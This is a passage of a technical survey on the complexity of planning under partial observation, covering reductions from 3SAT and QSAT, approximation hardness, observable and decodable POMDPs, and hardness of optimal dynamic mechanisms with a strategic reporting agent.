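Planning with beliefs instead of histories does not avoid the difficulty. The planner learns nothing about which clause the process drew, so each clause keeps probability $1/m$ until the end. But the planner does know which clauses the values so far have satisfied. The belief is therefore in effect a list of the clauses not yet satisfied, and with 100 clauses there can be up to 2¹⁰⁰ such lists.

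### Removing the observations or the randomness

If a formula has only existential variables, the same construction is a reduction from 3SAT. The planner then sets every variable and has no coin tosses to observe, so the reduction works even if the planner observes nothing. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis used this reduction to show that planning in blind MDPs is NP-hard.

*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the construction with the formula (not $x_1$ or $x_3$ or $x_4$) and ($x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_4$). The list of actions "true, true, false, false" satisfies the second clause but not the first, so it loses 1/2 on average. Changing the last action to "true" satisfies both clauses and loses nothing. In general, a list that loses nothing is a satisfying assignment, so if the formula has none, every list loses at least $1/m$.

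The reduction requires that the planner not see which clause was drawn. For example, no assignment satisfies both "$x_1$" and "not $x_1$". A planner who saw the clause would set $x_1$ to true for the first and false for the second, and would never lose. A planner who can't see it has to use the same value for both and loses 1/2 on average. If the clause were visible, the process would be an ordinary MDP, which backward induction solves quickly by treating each clause separately.

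An algorithm can check a proposed list of $T$ actions with about $T\cdot|S|^2$ multiplications, so blind planning is also in NP and therefore NP-complete. The process may contain any number of coin tosses, but the planner can't react to them, so its plan is a single list of actions whatever the outcomes.

The complexity also falls to NP if the planner receives observations but nothing random happens after the start. In a deterministic POMDP, the first state is random, but each later state follows from the previous state and action, and each observation follows from the current state. Under a fixed policy, each possible first state leads to exactly one history, so at most $|S|$ histories can occur in any round, and the policy only has to list an action for each. With 1,000 states and 30 rounds, that is at most 30,000 actions, which an algorithm can check by running the process once from each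 first state. Bovy and colleagues credit the bound to Michael Littman, who published it in 1996. Deterministic POMDPs are still NP-hard, because the only random step in the 3SAT construction is the initial draw of a clause.

The QSAT construction does not fit this model because it tosses a new coin for each universal variable. Tossing all the coins in advance and storing the results in the first state would require about a million copies of every other state for just 20 universal variables. The proof of PSPACE-hardness thus depends on chance events that occur throughout the process, which the planner can observe and respond to.

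### Seeing the state some of the time

Many real systems fall between the MDP and the blind MDP. A sensor might work only in some rounds, for example. In October 2026 Bovy and colleagues classified several such models:

- In an *intermittently observable* MDP, the planner sees the exact state with a fixed probability in each round and otherwise sees nothing.
- In a *semi-observable* MDP, the probability of seeing the state may differ from state to state.
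- In a *revealing* POMDP, every state also has some chance of revealing itself, but in the remaining rounds the planner may receive ordinary partial observations.

Planning is NP-complete in the intermittently observable and semi-observable models, but PSPACE-hard in revealing POMDPs.

The NP result holds because once the planner sees the state, everything before it is irrelevant. Until the next sighting, the planner receives only blanks and knows which actions the policy prescribes. The best action therefore depends only on the last state seen, the round in which the planner saw it and the current round. With 100 states and 20 rounds, a policy needs 21,000 entries for these combinations, plus 20 for when the planner has not yet seen the state. An algorithm can check a policy of this size in polynomial time.

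In a semi-observable MDP, a blank observation can still change the planner's belief about the state. Suppose the factory machine is worn with probability 1/2, and a warning light comes on half the time when it is worn and never when it is good. If the light stays off, the probability of wear falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3. Such updates don't enlarge the policy, because the planner can work out the effect of a run of blanks in advance.

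To prove that intermittently observable MDPs are NP-hard, Bovy and colleagues take the blind MDP from the 3SAT reduction and reveal the state with probability 1/2 in each round. With probability $2^{-T}$ the planner never sees it. In that case, a deterministic policy $\pi$ just follows some fixed list of actions $\pi'$. No reward in the construction is positive, so good luck in the other cases cannot make up for a loss in this one:

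$$V_{\text{intermittent}}(\pi)\;\le\;2^{-T}\,V_{\text{blind}}(\pi').$$

A policy with zero expected loss therefore contains a list with zero expected loss in the blind MDP, and that list is a satisfying assignment.

The same argument, applied to the POMDP from the QSAT reduction, shows that planning in revealing POMDPs is PSPACE-hard. The planner sees the coin tosses between the times the state is revealed, so the number of relevant histories can still double in every round.

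These hardness proofs rely entirely on very unlikely cases. Over 20 rounds, the chance of never seeing the state is less than one in a million, so a planner who accepts a small expected loss could ignore that case. The proofs show that occasional sightings don't make the exact problem easier in the worst case, but they do not imply that sightings are useless in practice. For infinite horizons, the revealing assumption makes several questions decidable that are undecidable for general POMDPs, such as the highest probability with which a planner can eventually reach a target state.

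### Planning for the worst of several models

In a multi-environment POMDP, the planner has a finite list of possible models but no probabilities for them, and wants a policy that maximizes the worst-case expected reward across the models. For example, a robot's designers might not know which of three descriptions of its motors is correct. In May 2026 Brice and colleagues proved that this problem is also PSPACE-complete. It is PSPACE-hard because a list with one model is an ordinary POMDP, but proving that it is in PSPACE takes more work.

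The planner may need to randomise. Suppose action $a$ earns 1 only in the second model and action $b$ earns 1 only in the first. Either action alone guarantees only 0, while a coin toss between them guarantees 1/2 on average. Brice and colleagues add two more actions, neither of which is best in either model, and a coin toss between those two guarantees 3/4 on average.

The depth-first search for ordinary POMDPs keeps the better of two numbers at each step. With several models, each policy has a list of expected rewards, one per model, and it may be unclear which of two lists is better. With two models, each deterministic policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its two expected rewards. Randomising between policies reaches any point in the polygon they span. The point with the best guaranteed reward lies on the polygon's edge, so mixing two deterministic policies is enough. Brice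 and colleagues prove that $n$ models never require mixing more than $n$ deterministic policies.

Their algorithm guesses these $n$ policies one action at a time, in depth-first order. After guessing the part of a policy that follows a given history, it computes that part's expected reward in each model, keeps those $n$ numbers and erases the actions. At the end it has $n$ lists of $n$ numbers and checks whether some mixture of the policies reaches the target in every model. By Savitch's theorem, any guessing algorithm that uses polynomial memory can be converted into one that doesn't guess and uses roughly the square of that memory.

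Brice and colleagues also give a direct algorithm that uses less memory than this conversion, but they consider it far too slow to use. They wrote a faster algorithm for practical use, though it can require exponential memory. It solved a problem with 574 states, 35 possible starting states and a horizon of 5 in about 13 minutes, while the previous best program ran out of time after an hour. The longest horizon it solved in any test was 7, and the horizon affected the running time more than anything else.

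The general problem stays in the same complexity class, but some easier versions become much harder. The table below combines these results with those of Bovy and colleagues.

| What the planner sees | One known model | Worst of several models |
|---|---|---|
| The state (MDP) | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nothing (blind MDP) | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Partial observations, with no randomness after the start | NP-complete | NP-complete |
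| The state at times, otherwise nothing | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| The state at times, otherwise partial observations | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Partial observations (POMDP) | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Bovy and colleagues explain the difference by considering a model drawn at random and hidden from the planner. A hidden draw from several blind MDPs is a larger blind MDP whose state includes the drawn model. Its best policy is still a list of $T$ actions, so the worst-case problem needs at most $n$ such lists. An algorithm can check them quickly and find the best mixture by linear programming. The same reasoning applies to deterministic POMDPs. But a hidden draw from several MDPs is no longer an MDP, because the planner doesn't see which model applies.

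Planning in MDPs with several possible models is PSPACE-hard even if the models differ only in how they label the states. Suppose the process draws one of two clauses and shows the planner a red or blue label. Red stands for the first clause in one model and the second clause in the other, and blue stands for the remaining clause. A planner who sees red can't tell which clause has to be satisfied, so to avoid any loss in either model, the planner's subsequent choices must satisfy both. With $m$ clauses, $m$ models that rotate the labels have the same effect. This reproduces the QSAT construction, although each model on its own is fully observable.

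Worst-case planning remains in NP if the models are intermittently observable and differ only in the probability that the planner sees the state, provided that this probability is never zero or one. A higher probability never reduces the best achievable reward, so the planner can prepare for the model with the lowest one. In semi-observable MDPs, one model may reveal some states more often and another model may reveal others more often, so there may be no single worst case. Bovy and colleagues prove that worst-case planning for semi-observable MDPs is PSPACE-hard.

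### Two controllers with separate observations

Planning becomes harder still if two controllers work towards the same reward but each sees only its own observations. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this problem is NEXP-complete when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP is the class of questions in which every "yes" has a proof of at most exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time. Here, the two controllers' policy tables are such a proof. NEXP is known to be larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem, whether or not P = NP. The depth-first search can't settle one branch, erase it and treat the next separately, because a controller must act the same way in all cases that look the same to it, even if the other controller has seen different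 things. The hardness proof uses the problem of covering an $n\times n$ board with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. Each controller receives one random square and answers with a tile for it, and the pair incurs a penalty if their answers conflict. Since neither knows the other's square, they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both answer from the same correct tiling of the whole board. A board with 2²⁰ squares on each side has about a trillion squares, but 40 bits are enough to identify any of them, and the process finishes in 84 rounds. The result holds even if the two controllers' observations together always reveal the exact state.

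## How far approximation helps under partial observation

The proof that POMDP planning is PSPACE-hard produces planning problems whose optimal values can differ by as little as one hundred-millionth. A planner who accepts a small loss can ignore such differences, so the proof leaves open whether near-optimal planning is easy. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2001), Christopher Lusena, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction, even 1%, of the value of the best history-dependent policy unless P = PSPACE. The same is true for blind MDPs unless P = NP. Both results hold even if no reward is negative.

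### Widening a small gap

In the 3SAT reduction for blind MDPs, the process draws one of $m$ clauses and the planner sets the variables without seeing anything. Suppose the planner earns 1 if its assignment satisfies the drawn clause and 0 otherwise. The optimum is 1 for a satisfiable formula and at most $1-1/m$ for an unsatisfiable one. With 100 clauses, an unsatisfiable formula could have an optimum of 0.99, too close to 1 for a rough approximation to tell the two cases apart.

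Lusena and colleagues widen the gap by chaining $m^2$ copies of this process. The planner enters the next copy only if it satisfies the clause in the current one, and it earns 1 only by getting through them all. Every copy draws a new clause. The planner may change its assignment from copy to copy, but this doesn't help, since it knows nothing about any of the draws. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the chance of getting through is at most

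$$\left(1-\frac1m\right)^{m^2}\le e^{-m}.$$

If the formula is unsatisfiable and has 100 clauses, 69 copies lower the optimum to just below one half, and all 10,000 lower it to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If the formula is satisfiable, the planner repeats a satisfying assignment in every copy and the optimum stays at 1. The chained process is only $m^2$ times larger than the original, so the reduction still takes polynomial time.

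Chaining alone needs too many copies for the quantified formulas behind the PSPACE result. With 20 universal variables and 100 clauses, opening a wide gap could take on the order of a hundred million copies, and each further universal variable would double the number. Lusena and colleagues therefore start from formulas that already have a wide gap. In stochastic satisfiability, fair coins set some variables and a player sets the others, trying to make the formula true. Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem on interactive proofs implies that, for any constant $c$, any PSPACE problem translates into formulas of this kind for which the player's best chance of success is either above $1-2^{-c}$ or below $2^{-c}$. With $c=3$, the chance is above 7/8 or below 1/8.

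To keep the number of states small, the construction makes the planner repeat its assignment and checks a single variable:

1. The process secretly picks one variable and guesses its value.
2. The planner and the coins set all the variables in order, and the planner sees the results. If the secret guess turns out wrong, which happens half the time, the copy ends without a reward.
3. The process goes through the formula and asks the planner for the value of each variable it meets. If the answers satisfy the formula, the planner earns 2.
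4. If the planner gives a false value for the secretly chosen variable, it earns nothing in this copy or any later one.

An honest planner's expected reward per copy equals its chance of making the formula true, because the reward of 2 makes up for the half of runs that end early. A dishonest planner can claim whatever values would satisfy the formula, but with $n$ variables, each such attempt has at least a $1/(2n)$ chance of permanently ending its rewards. It gains less than 1 on average from each attempt, and Lusena and colleagues prove that cheating adds at most $2n$ in total, however many copies follow one another.

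Honest earnings, however, keep growing with the number of copies. With 40 variables, $c=3$ and 320 copies, the optimum is above 320 × 7/8 = 280 if the player has a good strategy and below 320/8 + 80 = 120 otherwise. An algorithm that always reported a number between half the optimum and the optimum would report more than 140 in the first case and less than 120 in the second, so it would solve the original PSPACE problem. Extending the argument to smaller fractions requires a larger $c$ and more copies, but the number of copies remains proportional to $n$.

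Approximation remains hard even for policies that use only the current observation and ignore the time. In another reduction from 3SAT, the process goes through the clauses, and the planner observes the name of each variable whose value is needed. Such a policy must give the same answer whenever it sees the same name, so it defines a truth assignment. It earns 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if not. When the formula is satisfiable, the average over all policies is above 0, so any policy that is at least average earns 1. Even finding a policy that is no worse than average is therefore NP-hard.

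### Relative and additive guarantees

An additive error of 5 guarantees nothing when the optimum is 4, but the user can multiply all rewards by 1,000 before running the algorithm. The optimum is then 4,000, so the algorithm returns a value of at least 3,995, which is at least 3.995 in the original units.

The user doesn't know the optimum but can compute a lower bound on it. If rewards are never negative and some policy earns a positive reward, the optimum is at least the smallest positive reward times the $T$th power of the smallest positive transition probability. This bound may be tiny, but it has only polynomially many digits, so the user can choose a large enough multiplier for the rewards. Lusena and colleagues conclude that a polynomial-time algorithm with a fixed additive error exists exactly when polynomial-time algorithms exist for every relative error. So if no polynomial-time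 algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum, none can guarantee a constant additive error either.

The scaling trick works only if rewards have no upper limit. If the total reward must lie between 0 and 1, allowing a fixed additive error does relax the problem, but the general problem remains hard. In the example with 320 copies, the largest possible total is 640. Dividing all rewards by 640 leaves an optimum above 0.43 in one case and below 0.19 in the other, so even approximating the optimum to within 0.1 is hard.

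### Why the horizon has to be finite

With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can solve the planning problem, however long it runs. This theorem of Madani, Hanks and Condon holds even for blind MDPs. Its proof relies on the undecidability of the emptiness problem for probabilistic finite automata. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2024) describes such an automaton as an algorithm that reads a string of symbols from left to right with finite memory and may flip coins, so it accepts each string with some probability. The emptiness problem is to decide whether the automaton accepts no string with probability above a given threshold.

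A blind MDP is almost the same as a probabilistic automaton. The symbols are actions, a string is a plan, and the probability of acceptance is the expected reward at the end. An algorithm that tried plans in order of length would eventually find a good plan if one existed, but would otherwise run forever. Boutilier and colleagues explain that finitely many states can give rise to infinitely many beliefs, so a planner may have to search infinitely many plans. With a finite horizon, there are only finitely many histories and deterministic policies, so the search must end.

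Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, only partly restores this. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and loses a tenth of its weight per round, everything after the first 88 rounds is worth less than 0.001, so solving an 88-round problem gives the value to within 0.001. But it remains undecidable whether the value is at least $B$, because the optimum may be too close to $B$ for any fixed number of rounds to be enough to tell.

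If the planner maximizes its long-run average reward, cutting off the process does not help, because no finite number of early rounds affects the average. Lusena and colleagues show that even approximation is then impossible. They use a construction by Madani and colleagues that turns a computer program into a blind MDP. If the program halts, some policy has an average close to 1, and otherwise every policy has an average close to 0. An algorithm that approximated the optimum within any constant factor could therefore decide whether programs halt, which Turing proved impossible. Some special classes are easier. *Uniform Value and Decidability in Ergodic Blind Stochastic Games* (2024) reports that the value can be approximated for "ergodic" blind MDPs, in which the influence of the starting state fades, although computing it exactly is still undecidable.

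### Informative observations

In the blind construction, the planner receives no information about the hidden clause. Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi noticed this and asked in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* whether planning becomes easier when every observation is at least somewhat informative.

Let $\|b-b'\|_1$ be the sum of the absolute differences between two beliefs, and let $\mathbb O b$ be the list of observation probabilities that belief $b$ predicts. A POMDP is $\gamma$-observable if

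$$\|\mathbb O b-\mathbb O b'\|_1\ \ge\ \gamma\,\|b-b'\|_1\qquad\text{for all beliefs } b,b'.$$

Different beliefs must therefore lead to different predictions. The constant $\gamma$ is 1 if the observation identifies the state and 0 in a blind MDP. In the factory example, a good machine spoils 10% of test parts and a worn one spoils 50%. If two operators' estimates of the probability that the machine is worn differ by 10 percentage points, their predicted probabilities of a spoiled part differ by 4 points, so $\gamma=0.4$. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has $\gamma=1/2$, whatever the number of states.

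The condition restricts the observations but not the transitions. This is convenient because engineers can often install better sensors but may be unable to change how a system behaves. However, the condition requires at least as many possible observations as states.

It is not enough for each *pair of states* to produce different observations. Suppose there are three clauses and four symbols, and two states stand for each clause:

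| Clause | Symbols in one state | Symbols in the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a or b | c or d |
| 2 | a or c | b or d |
| 3 | a or d | b or c |

No two states have the same pair of symbols. But if the process moves to one of a clause's two states at random in every round, all four symbols are equally likely whichever clause applies, so the planner learns nothing about which one it is. Golowich and colleagues use a larger version of this design to show that, under a standard assumption about 3SAT, the pairwise condition is not enough for fast approximate planning.

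For $\gamma$-observable POMDPs, they give an algorithm that remembers only the last $L$ actions and observations. It pretends that all states were equally likely $L$ rounds ago, calculates a belief from what has happened since, and applies backward induction to every possible window of $L$ rounds. If each round's reward lies between 0 and 1, the resulting policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, and the running time is

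$$T\,(|O||A|)^{\,C\log(|S|T/\varepsilon)/\gamma^4}$$

for some constant $C$. For fixed $\gamma$ this is quasipolynomial, meaning that the exponent grows like a power of the logarithm of the input size. The difference from exponential growth is large. If $K=1000$, then $K^{\log_2 K}$ is about 10³⁰, while $2^K$ is about 10³⁰¹.

### How beliefs forget their starting point

The algorithm works only if starting from the wrong belief $L$ rounds ago makes little difference now. The tiger problem shows why this is plausible. Suppose one player initially gives a 50% probability that the tiger is on the left, and another gives 90%. Both then hear it on the right three times. Each signal is correct 85% of the time, so their beliefs fall to about 0.5% and 4.7%, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to about 4.

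A misleading signal can push the two beliefs apart again, so the proof has to work with averages. It compares the true belief $b$ with the approximate belief $b'$ using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly $b'$ predicts what $b$ predicts. When the state moves, both beliefs pass through the same random step, which cannot increase the divergence. After an observation, the average divergence falls by exactly the divergence between the two predictions of that observation:

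$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(b_{\text{new}}\,\|\,b'_{\text{new}})\big]=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,b')-\mathrm{KL}(\mathbb O b\,\|\,\mathbb O b').$$

Observability ensures that the last term is positive whenever the beliefs differ. But a direct calculation gives a window of about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ rounds. Errors accumulate over the horizon, so the planner needs an accuracy much finer than $1/T$, which would make the window longer than the horizon.

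Golowich and colleagues get a faster rate by considering how the divergence varies from one observation to another. Either it varies a lot, or the two predictions differ by more than the direct calculation assumes. In both cases the average *square root* of the divergence shrinks by a constant factor, as long as the divergence is not too large. A refined version of the argument, using a different divergence, shows that the expected distance between the beliefs falls exponentially, so the window only has to grow with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. But the proof guarantees a reduction of only $\gamma^4/2^{40}$ per round, which would make the window trillions of rounds long. The result is useful for classifying the problem, but nobody could run the algorithm with a window that long.

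### A matching lower bound

Golowich and colleagues also show that a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely. They assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that no algorithm can solve 3SAT with $n$ variables in time $2^{o(n)}$, where $o(n)$ stands for any function that grows more slowly than $n$. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP.

The reduction again draws a hidden clause and lets the planner set the variables, but a sensor now shows the full state with probability $\gamma$ in each round and a random state otherwise. Suppose there are 200 variables and $\gamma=1/2$. If the planner set one variable per round, it would almost certainly learn the clause in time to satisfy it. Each action therefore sets 10 variables at once, which requires 1,024 possible actions but shortens the trial to 20 rounds. All 20 observations are then uninformative with probability about one in a million.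 When that happens, the planner has to choose its assignment without knowing the clause, and if the formula is unsatisfiable it fails with probability at least $1/m$. The process repeats the trial enough times that the planner succeeds in every trial with probability at most 1/2 if the formula is unsatisfiable. If the formula is satisfiable, the planner can always succeed by using a satisfying assignment.

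For fixed $\gamma$, the resulting POMDP has size $K$ exponential in $\sqrt n$, so $\log K$ is proportional to $\sqrt n$ and $K^{\log K}$ is exponential in $n$. An algorithm that found the value within 0.1 in $K^{o(\log K)}$ steps would solve 3SAT faster than the hypothesis allows. Quasipolynomial time is therefore the best one can expect. The dependence on $\gamma$ is less settled, since the lower bound has $1/\gamma$ in the exponent and the algorithm's running time has $1/\gamma^4$.

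### Decoding the state

Dobson and colleagues replaced observability with a weaker condition. A decoder is a rule $D$ that looks at the current observation and names a state, possibly at random. A POMDP is $\rho$-decodable if in every round there is a decoder that names the true state with probability at least $\rho$, whichever state that is:

$$\sum_{o} O(o\mid s)\,D(s\mid o)\ \ge\ \rho\qquad\text{for every state } s.$$

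For the factory machine, consider a decoder that always outputs "worn" when the part is spoiled. When the part is sound, it outputs "good" with probability 5/7 and "worn" with probability 2/7. This decoder is correct with probability 9/14, or about 64%, in both states, and no decoder has a better worst case. Every POMDP is at least $1/|S|$-decodable because a decoder can pick a state uniformly at random, so the condition is useful only when $\rho$ is well above $1/|S|$.

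If the planner learned the true state for certain at the end of each round, it could discard everything earlier. A decoder provides less. It is sometimes right, but the planner can't tell when. Dobson and colleagues show that this is still enough to compress the history:

1. After every observation, the planner runs the decoder and records the state it names.
2. The decoder may be right more often in some states than in others. For the analysis, only some correct answers count as "reveals", chosen so that a reveal occurs with probability exactly $\rho/2$ in every round, whatever the state and the past.
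3. The chance that $L$ given rounds pass without a reveal is $(1-\rho/2)^L$. Ignoring such runs costs at most $T^2(1-\rho/2)^L$ in expected reward.
4. The planner doesn't know when the last reveal took place, so it keeps a probability for each possibility from 0 to $L-1$ rounds ago.
5. For each possibility, it can calculate the present belief, starting from the state named in that round and using the actions and observations since then.

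Suppose the last reveal was in the current round with probability 0.6, one round ago with probability 0.3 and two rounds ago with probability 0.1. The planner's belief is then a weighted average of three beliefs, with those probabilities as weights. The planner needs only the old weights, the recent record and the new observation to update the weights. It rounds them to a grid so that there are finitely many cases, and applies backward induction to all combinations of recent records and rounded weights.

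Unlike the fixed window of Golowich and colleagues, this method's weights can carry information from the distant past, so the argument works even if old observations affect the belief for a long time. Dobson and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups of states. The process reshuffles the state within its group every round but never changes the group. Half of all observations name two states, one from each group, and one of the two is the true state. The other half are one of two symbols that give weak evidence about the group. With 1,000 states per group, one symbol makes up 50.8% of these observations in the first group and 49.2% in the second. Learning the group takes a number of observations proportional to the number of states, so a short window is not enough to recover the belief. But a decoder that picks one of the two named states at random is right at least a quarter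 of the time.

The running time is at most a polynomial in the input size multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{C_1|A||O||S|T}{\varepsilon}\right)^{C_2\log(C_3T/\varepsilon)/\rho}$$

for constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$. This is quasipolynomial for any fixed $\rho$. The length of the recent record is

$$L=\min\left\{T,\ \left\lceil\frac{2}{\rho}\ln\frac{4T^2}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil\right\}.$$

With 1,000 rounds, rewards between 0 and 1 in each, and a permitted total loss of 1, the memory window grows as follows:

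| Decoder's guaranteed success rate $\rho$ | Memory window in rounds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 61 |
| 25% | 122 |
| 10% | 305 |
| 5% | 609 |
| 2% | 1,000 (the whole history) |

Halving the success rate $\rho$ roughly doubles the window, until the window reaches the full horizon at a success rate of about 3%. The length of the horizon matters much less. At a success rate of 50%, ten times as many rounds would lengthen the window only from 61 to 80.

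These windows are far shorter than those in the earlier proof, but the algorithm is still impractical. With two states, two actions and two observations, each remembered round has eight possible records, so a window of 61 rounds has 8⁶¹ (about 10⁵⁵) possible records. Dobson and colleagues note that on observable POMDPs the running time from the earlier proof grows more slowly with the horizon.

The guarantee is additive and does not imply a relative one. To secure half of an optimum as small as $2^{-T}$, the planner would need $\varepsilon$ to be about $2^{-T}$, for which the formula gives a window as long as the whole history. Exact planning also remains hard. In Bovy and colleagues' PSPACE-hard revealing POMDPs, the planner sees the true state half the time, so these POMDPs are at least 1/2-decodable.

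### Comparing and checking the two conditions

Every $\gamma$-observable POMDP is at least $\gamma^2/9$-decodable. To prove this, Dobson and colleagues give each state a score that depends on the observation, so that on average the true state scores 1 and every other state scores 0. Observability allows scores that are never very large, and a decoder that picks each state with probability proportional to its squared score then achieves the required success rate. The bound can be very loose. For the factory machine it is less than 2%, while the actual decodability is 64%. Because constant observability implies constant decodability, the lower bound under the Exponential Time Hypothesis also applies to decodable POMDPs.

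The converse fails. Suppose a robot moves among 20 rooms on ten corridors, with two rooms on each, and its sensor reports only the corridor. A decoder that picks one of the two rooms at random is right half the time, so the problem is 1/2-decodable. But both rooms on a corridor produce the same observation, so the belief that puts all its probability on one room gives the same predictions as the belief that puts it all on the other, and $\gamma=0$. In 1996, Dmitri Burago, Michel de Rougemont and Anatol Slissenko had already found a polynomial-time approximation for sensors of this kind, provided that the state determines the observation and each observation fits only a few states. Decodability covers their case and also allows random errors.

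It is also easier to check, because the best decoder is the solution of a linear programme, which can be solved in polynomial time. The unknowns are the probabilities $D(s\mid o)$ and a lower bound $\rho$ on the success rate in every state. The programme maximises $\rho$, subject to the probabilities for each observation adding up to 1. With 100 states and 100 observations, it has 10,001 unknowns.

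Computing the best observability constant is NP-hard, because it requires finding the two beliefs that are hardest to tell apart. Dobson and colleagues prove this with a network whose points are the states. The sensor picks a random link and shows a plus or a minus. If the state is at one end of the link, the sign is always plus. At the other end it is always minus, and for all other states it is a coin toss. Now divide the points into two groups and compare the belief that the state is somewhere in the first group with the belief that it is somewhere in the second, treating all points within a group as equally likely. A link inside either group gives no help, because its two ends cancel out, so only links between the groups distinguish the beliefs. The observability constant is therefore proportional to the smallest possible value of

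$$\frac{\text{number of links between the groups}}{\text{size of one group}\times\text{size of the other}},$$

and finding the division that minimises this ratio, known as the sparsest cut, is NP-hard.

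## Why optimal dynamic mechanisms are hard to approximate

The agent sees the state in every round and the principal can ask about it, but asking helps only if the agent has a reason to answer truthfully. Zhang and Conitzer prove that when the horizon can be long, it is NP-hard to approximate the principal's best value within a factor of 7/8 + ε, for any ε > 0. In their proof, the agent wants the opposite of what the principal wants, so the principal learns nothing from the reports and has to plan without observing the state, as in a blind MDP.

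### The model

In each of $T$ rounds, the agent observes the current state and reports a state, which may be false. The principal then picks an action. The action and the true state determine a value $v^P_t$ for the principal, a value $v^A_t$ for the agent and the probabilities of the next state. The agent influences the process only through its reports. The two parties' values can be related in any way or not at all.

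Suppose the agent follows a reporting strategy $r$. Let $h$ be the true history of $t-1$ rounds, $r(h)$ the history that the principal has recorded, and $r(h,s)$ the agent's report in state $s$. The agent's expected utility from round $t$ onward is

$$u_A^{M,r}(h,s)=\sum_a \pi\big(r(h),r(h,s),a\big)\Big[v^A_t(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_t(s'\mid s,a)\,u_A^{M,r}\big(h+(s,a),s'\big)\Big]-p\big(r(h),r(h,s)\big).$$

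The probabilities $\pi$ and the payment $p$ depend on the agent's reports, while the values and the next state depend on the true state. The principal's utility has the same formula, with $v^P_t$ in place of $v^A_t$ and the payment added instead of subtracted.

The recorded history contains only reports and actions, so the mechanism cannot respond to the principal's payoffs, which might otherwise reveal something about the state. This fits the example of the company and its research group, since the company learns how good the research was only when the product launches.

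### Turning clauses into states

The proof is a reduction from MAX-SAT, which is the same as MAX-3SAT except that clauses may have any number of terms. Zhang and Conitzer adapt the reductions that earlier authors had used for POMDPs. Given a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, they construct a process with $n$ rounds, $m+1$ states and two actions:

1. There is one state for each clause and one finished state. The process starts in one of the clause states, each with probability $1/m$.
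2. In round $t$, the principal's action sets the variable $x_t$ to true or false.
3. If this value satisfies the clause, the principal earns 1 and the process moves to the finished state. Otherwise the principal earns nothing and the process stays where it is.
4. In the finished state the principal earns nothing more.
5. In every round, the agent earns 1 minus what the principal earns.

A formula with 40 variables and 100 clauses thus becomes a process with 40 rounds and 101 states. The principal's total is 1 if its actions satisfy the drawn clause and 0 otherwise, and the agent's total is $n-1$ or $n$. Nothing random happens after the initial draw. The process is almost the same as the one in the proof that blind planning is NP-hard, except that the agent now knows which clause was drawn.

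### Why the reports are worthless

The two totals always add up to $n$, so the agent loses whatever the principal gains. Zhang and Conitzer conclude that the principal can ignore the reports, because if its actions depended on them, the agent would choose the reports that led to the worst actions for the principal.

Suppose an agent in any incentive-compatible mechanism ignores the true clause, draws one of the $m$ clauses uniformly at random, and reports what an honest agent with that clause would report. The principal's actions then form an assignment independent of the true clause. Let $f^*$ be the largest share of clauses that any assignment satisfies. The principal's assignment satisfies the true clause with probability at most $f^*$, so the principal earns at most $f^*$ on average.

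Incentive compatibility requires honesty to be at least as good for the agent as this imitation. Since the agent's gains are the principal's losses, the principal can't earn more than $f^*$ from an honest agent either. The principal can earn exactly $f^*$ by announcing the best assignment in advance and ignoring all reports, which is incentive compatible because lying doesn't affect the outcome.

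Randomising does not help, since a lottery over assignments gives the principal only the average of their shares. The principal's best value is therefore $f^*$, and a polynomial-time algorithm that approximated it within 7/8 + ε would do the same for MAX-3SAT, which Håstad's theorem rules out unless P = NP.

An earlier hardness result depends on a ban on lotteries. In *On the Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design*, Papadimitriou, Pierrakos and colleagues (2014) consider a seller who offers one buyer an item now and another item later. They prove that finding the seller's best deterministic mechanism is NP-hard, even with only two rounds. Zhang and Conitzer's result needs many rounds but also covers randomised mechanisms.

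### An example with four clauses

One example has the clauses ($x_1$ or $x_2$), ($x_1$ or not $x_2$), (not $x_1$ or $x_2$) and (not $x_1$ or not $x_2$). Each rules out a different one of the four possible assignments, so every assignment satisfies exactly three clauses. The process has two rounds and five states.

If the agent is honest, the principal can satisfy whichever clause the agent reports and always earns 1. One memoryless policy that does this sets each variable to the value that appears in the clause reported in that round. A strategic agent can defeat this policy by reporting the opposite clause in both rounds:

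| True clause | Reported clause | Values the principal chooses | Principal's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ or $x_2$ | not $x_1$ or not $x_2$ | false, false | 0 |
| $x_1$ or not $x_2$ | not $x_1$ or $x_2$ | false, true | 0 |
| not $x_1$ or $x_2$ | $x_1$ or not $x_2$ | true, false | 0 |
| not $x_1$ or not $x_2$ | $x_1$ or $x_2$ | true, true | 0 |

The second report is obviously false, because if the first had been true, the principal's first action would have satisfied the clause and the process would already be in the finished state. A memoryless policy cannot take this into account, but even a principal who noticed it could not earn more than $f^*$, which is 3/4 here, because that limit applies to every mechanism.

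Several other policies are also optimal for an honest agent. For example, the principal can set $x_1$ to true whatever the agent reports, and then use the second report to satisfy the clause if it is still unsatisfied. A strategic agent can only exploit the second step, so this policy earns 1/2. The best incentive-compatible mechanism simply announces an assignment:

| Principal's rule | Earnings from an honest agent | Earnings from a strategic agent |
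|---|---|---|
| Always follow the reported clause | 1 | 0 |
| Set $x_1$ to true, then follow the reported clause | 1 | 1/2 |
| Set both variables to true and ignore the reports | 3/4 | 3/4 |

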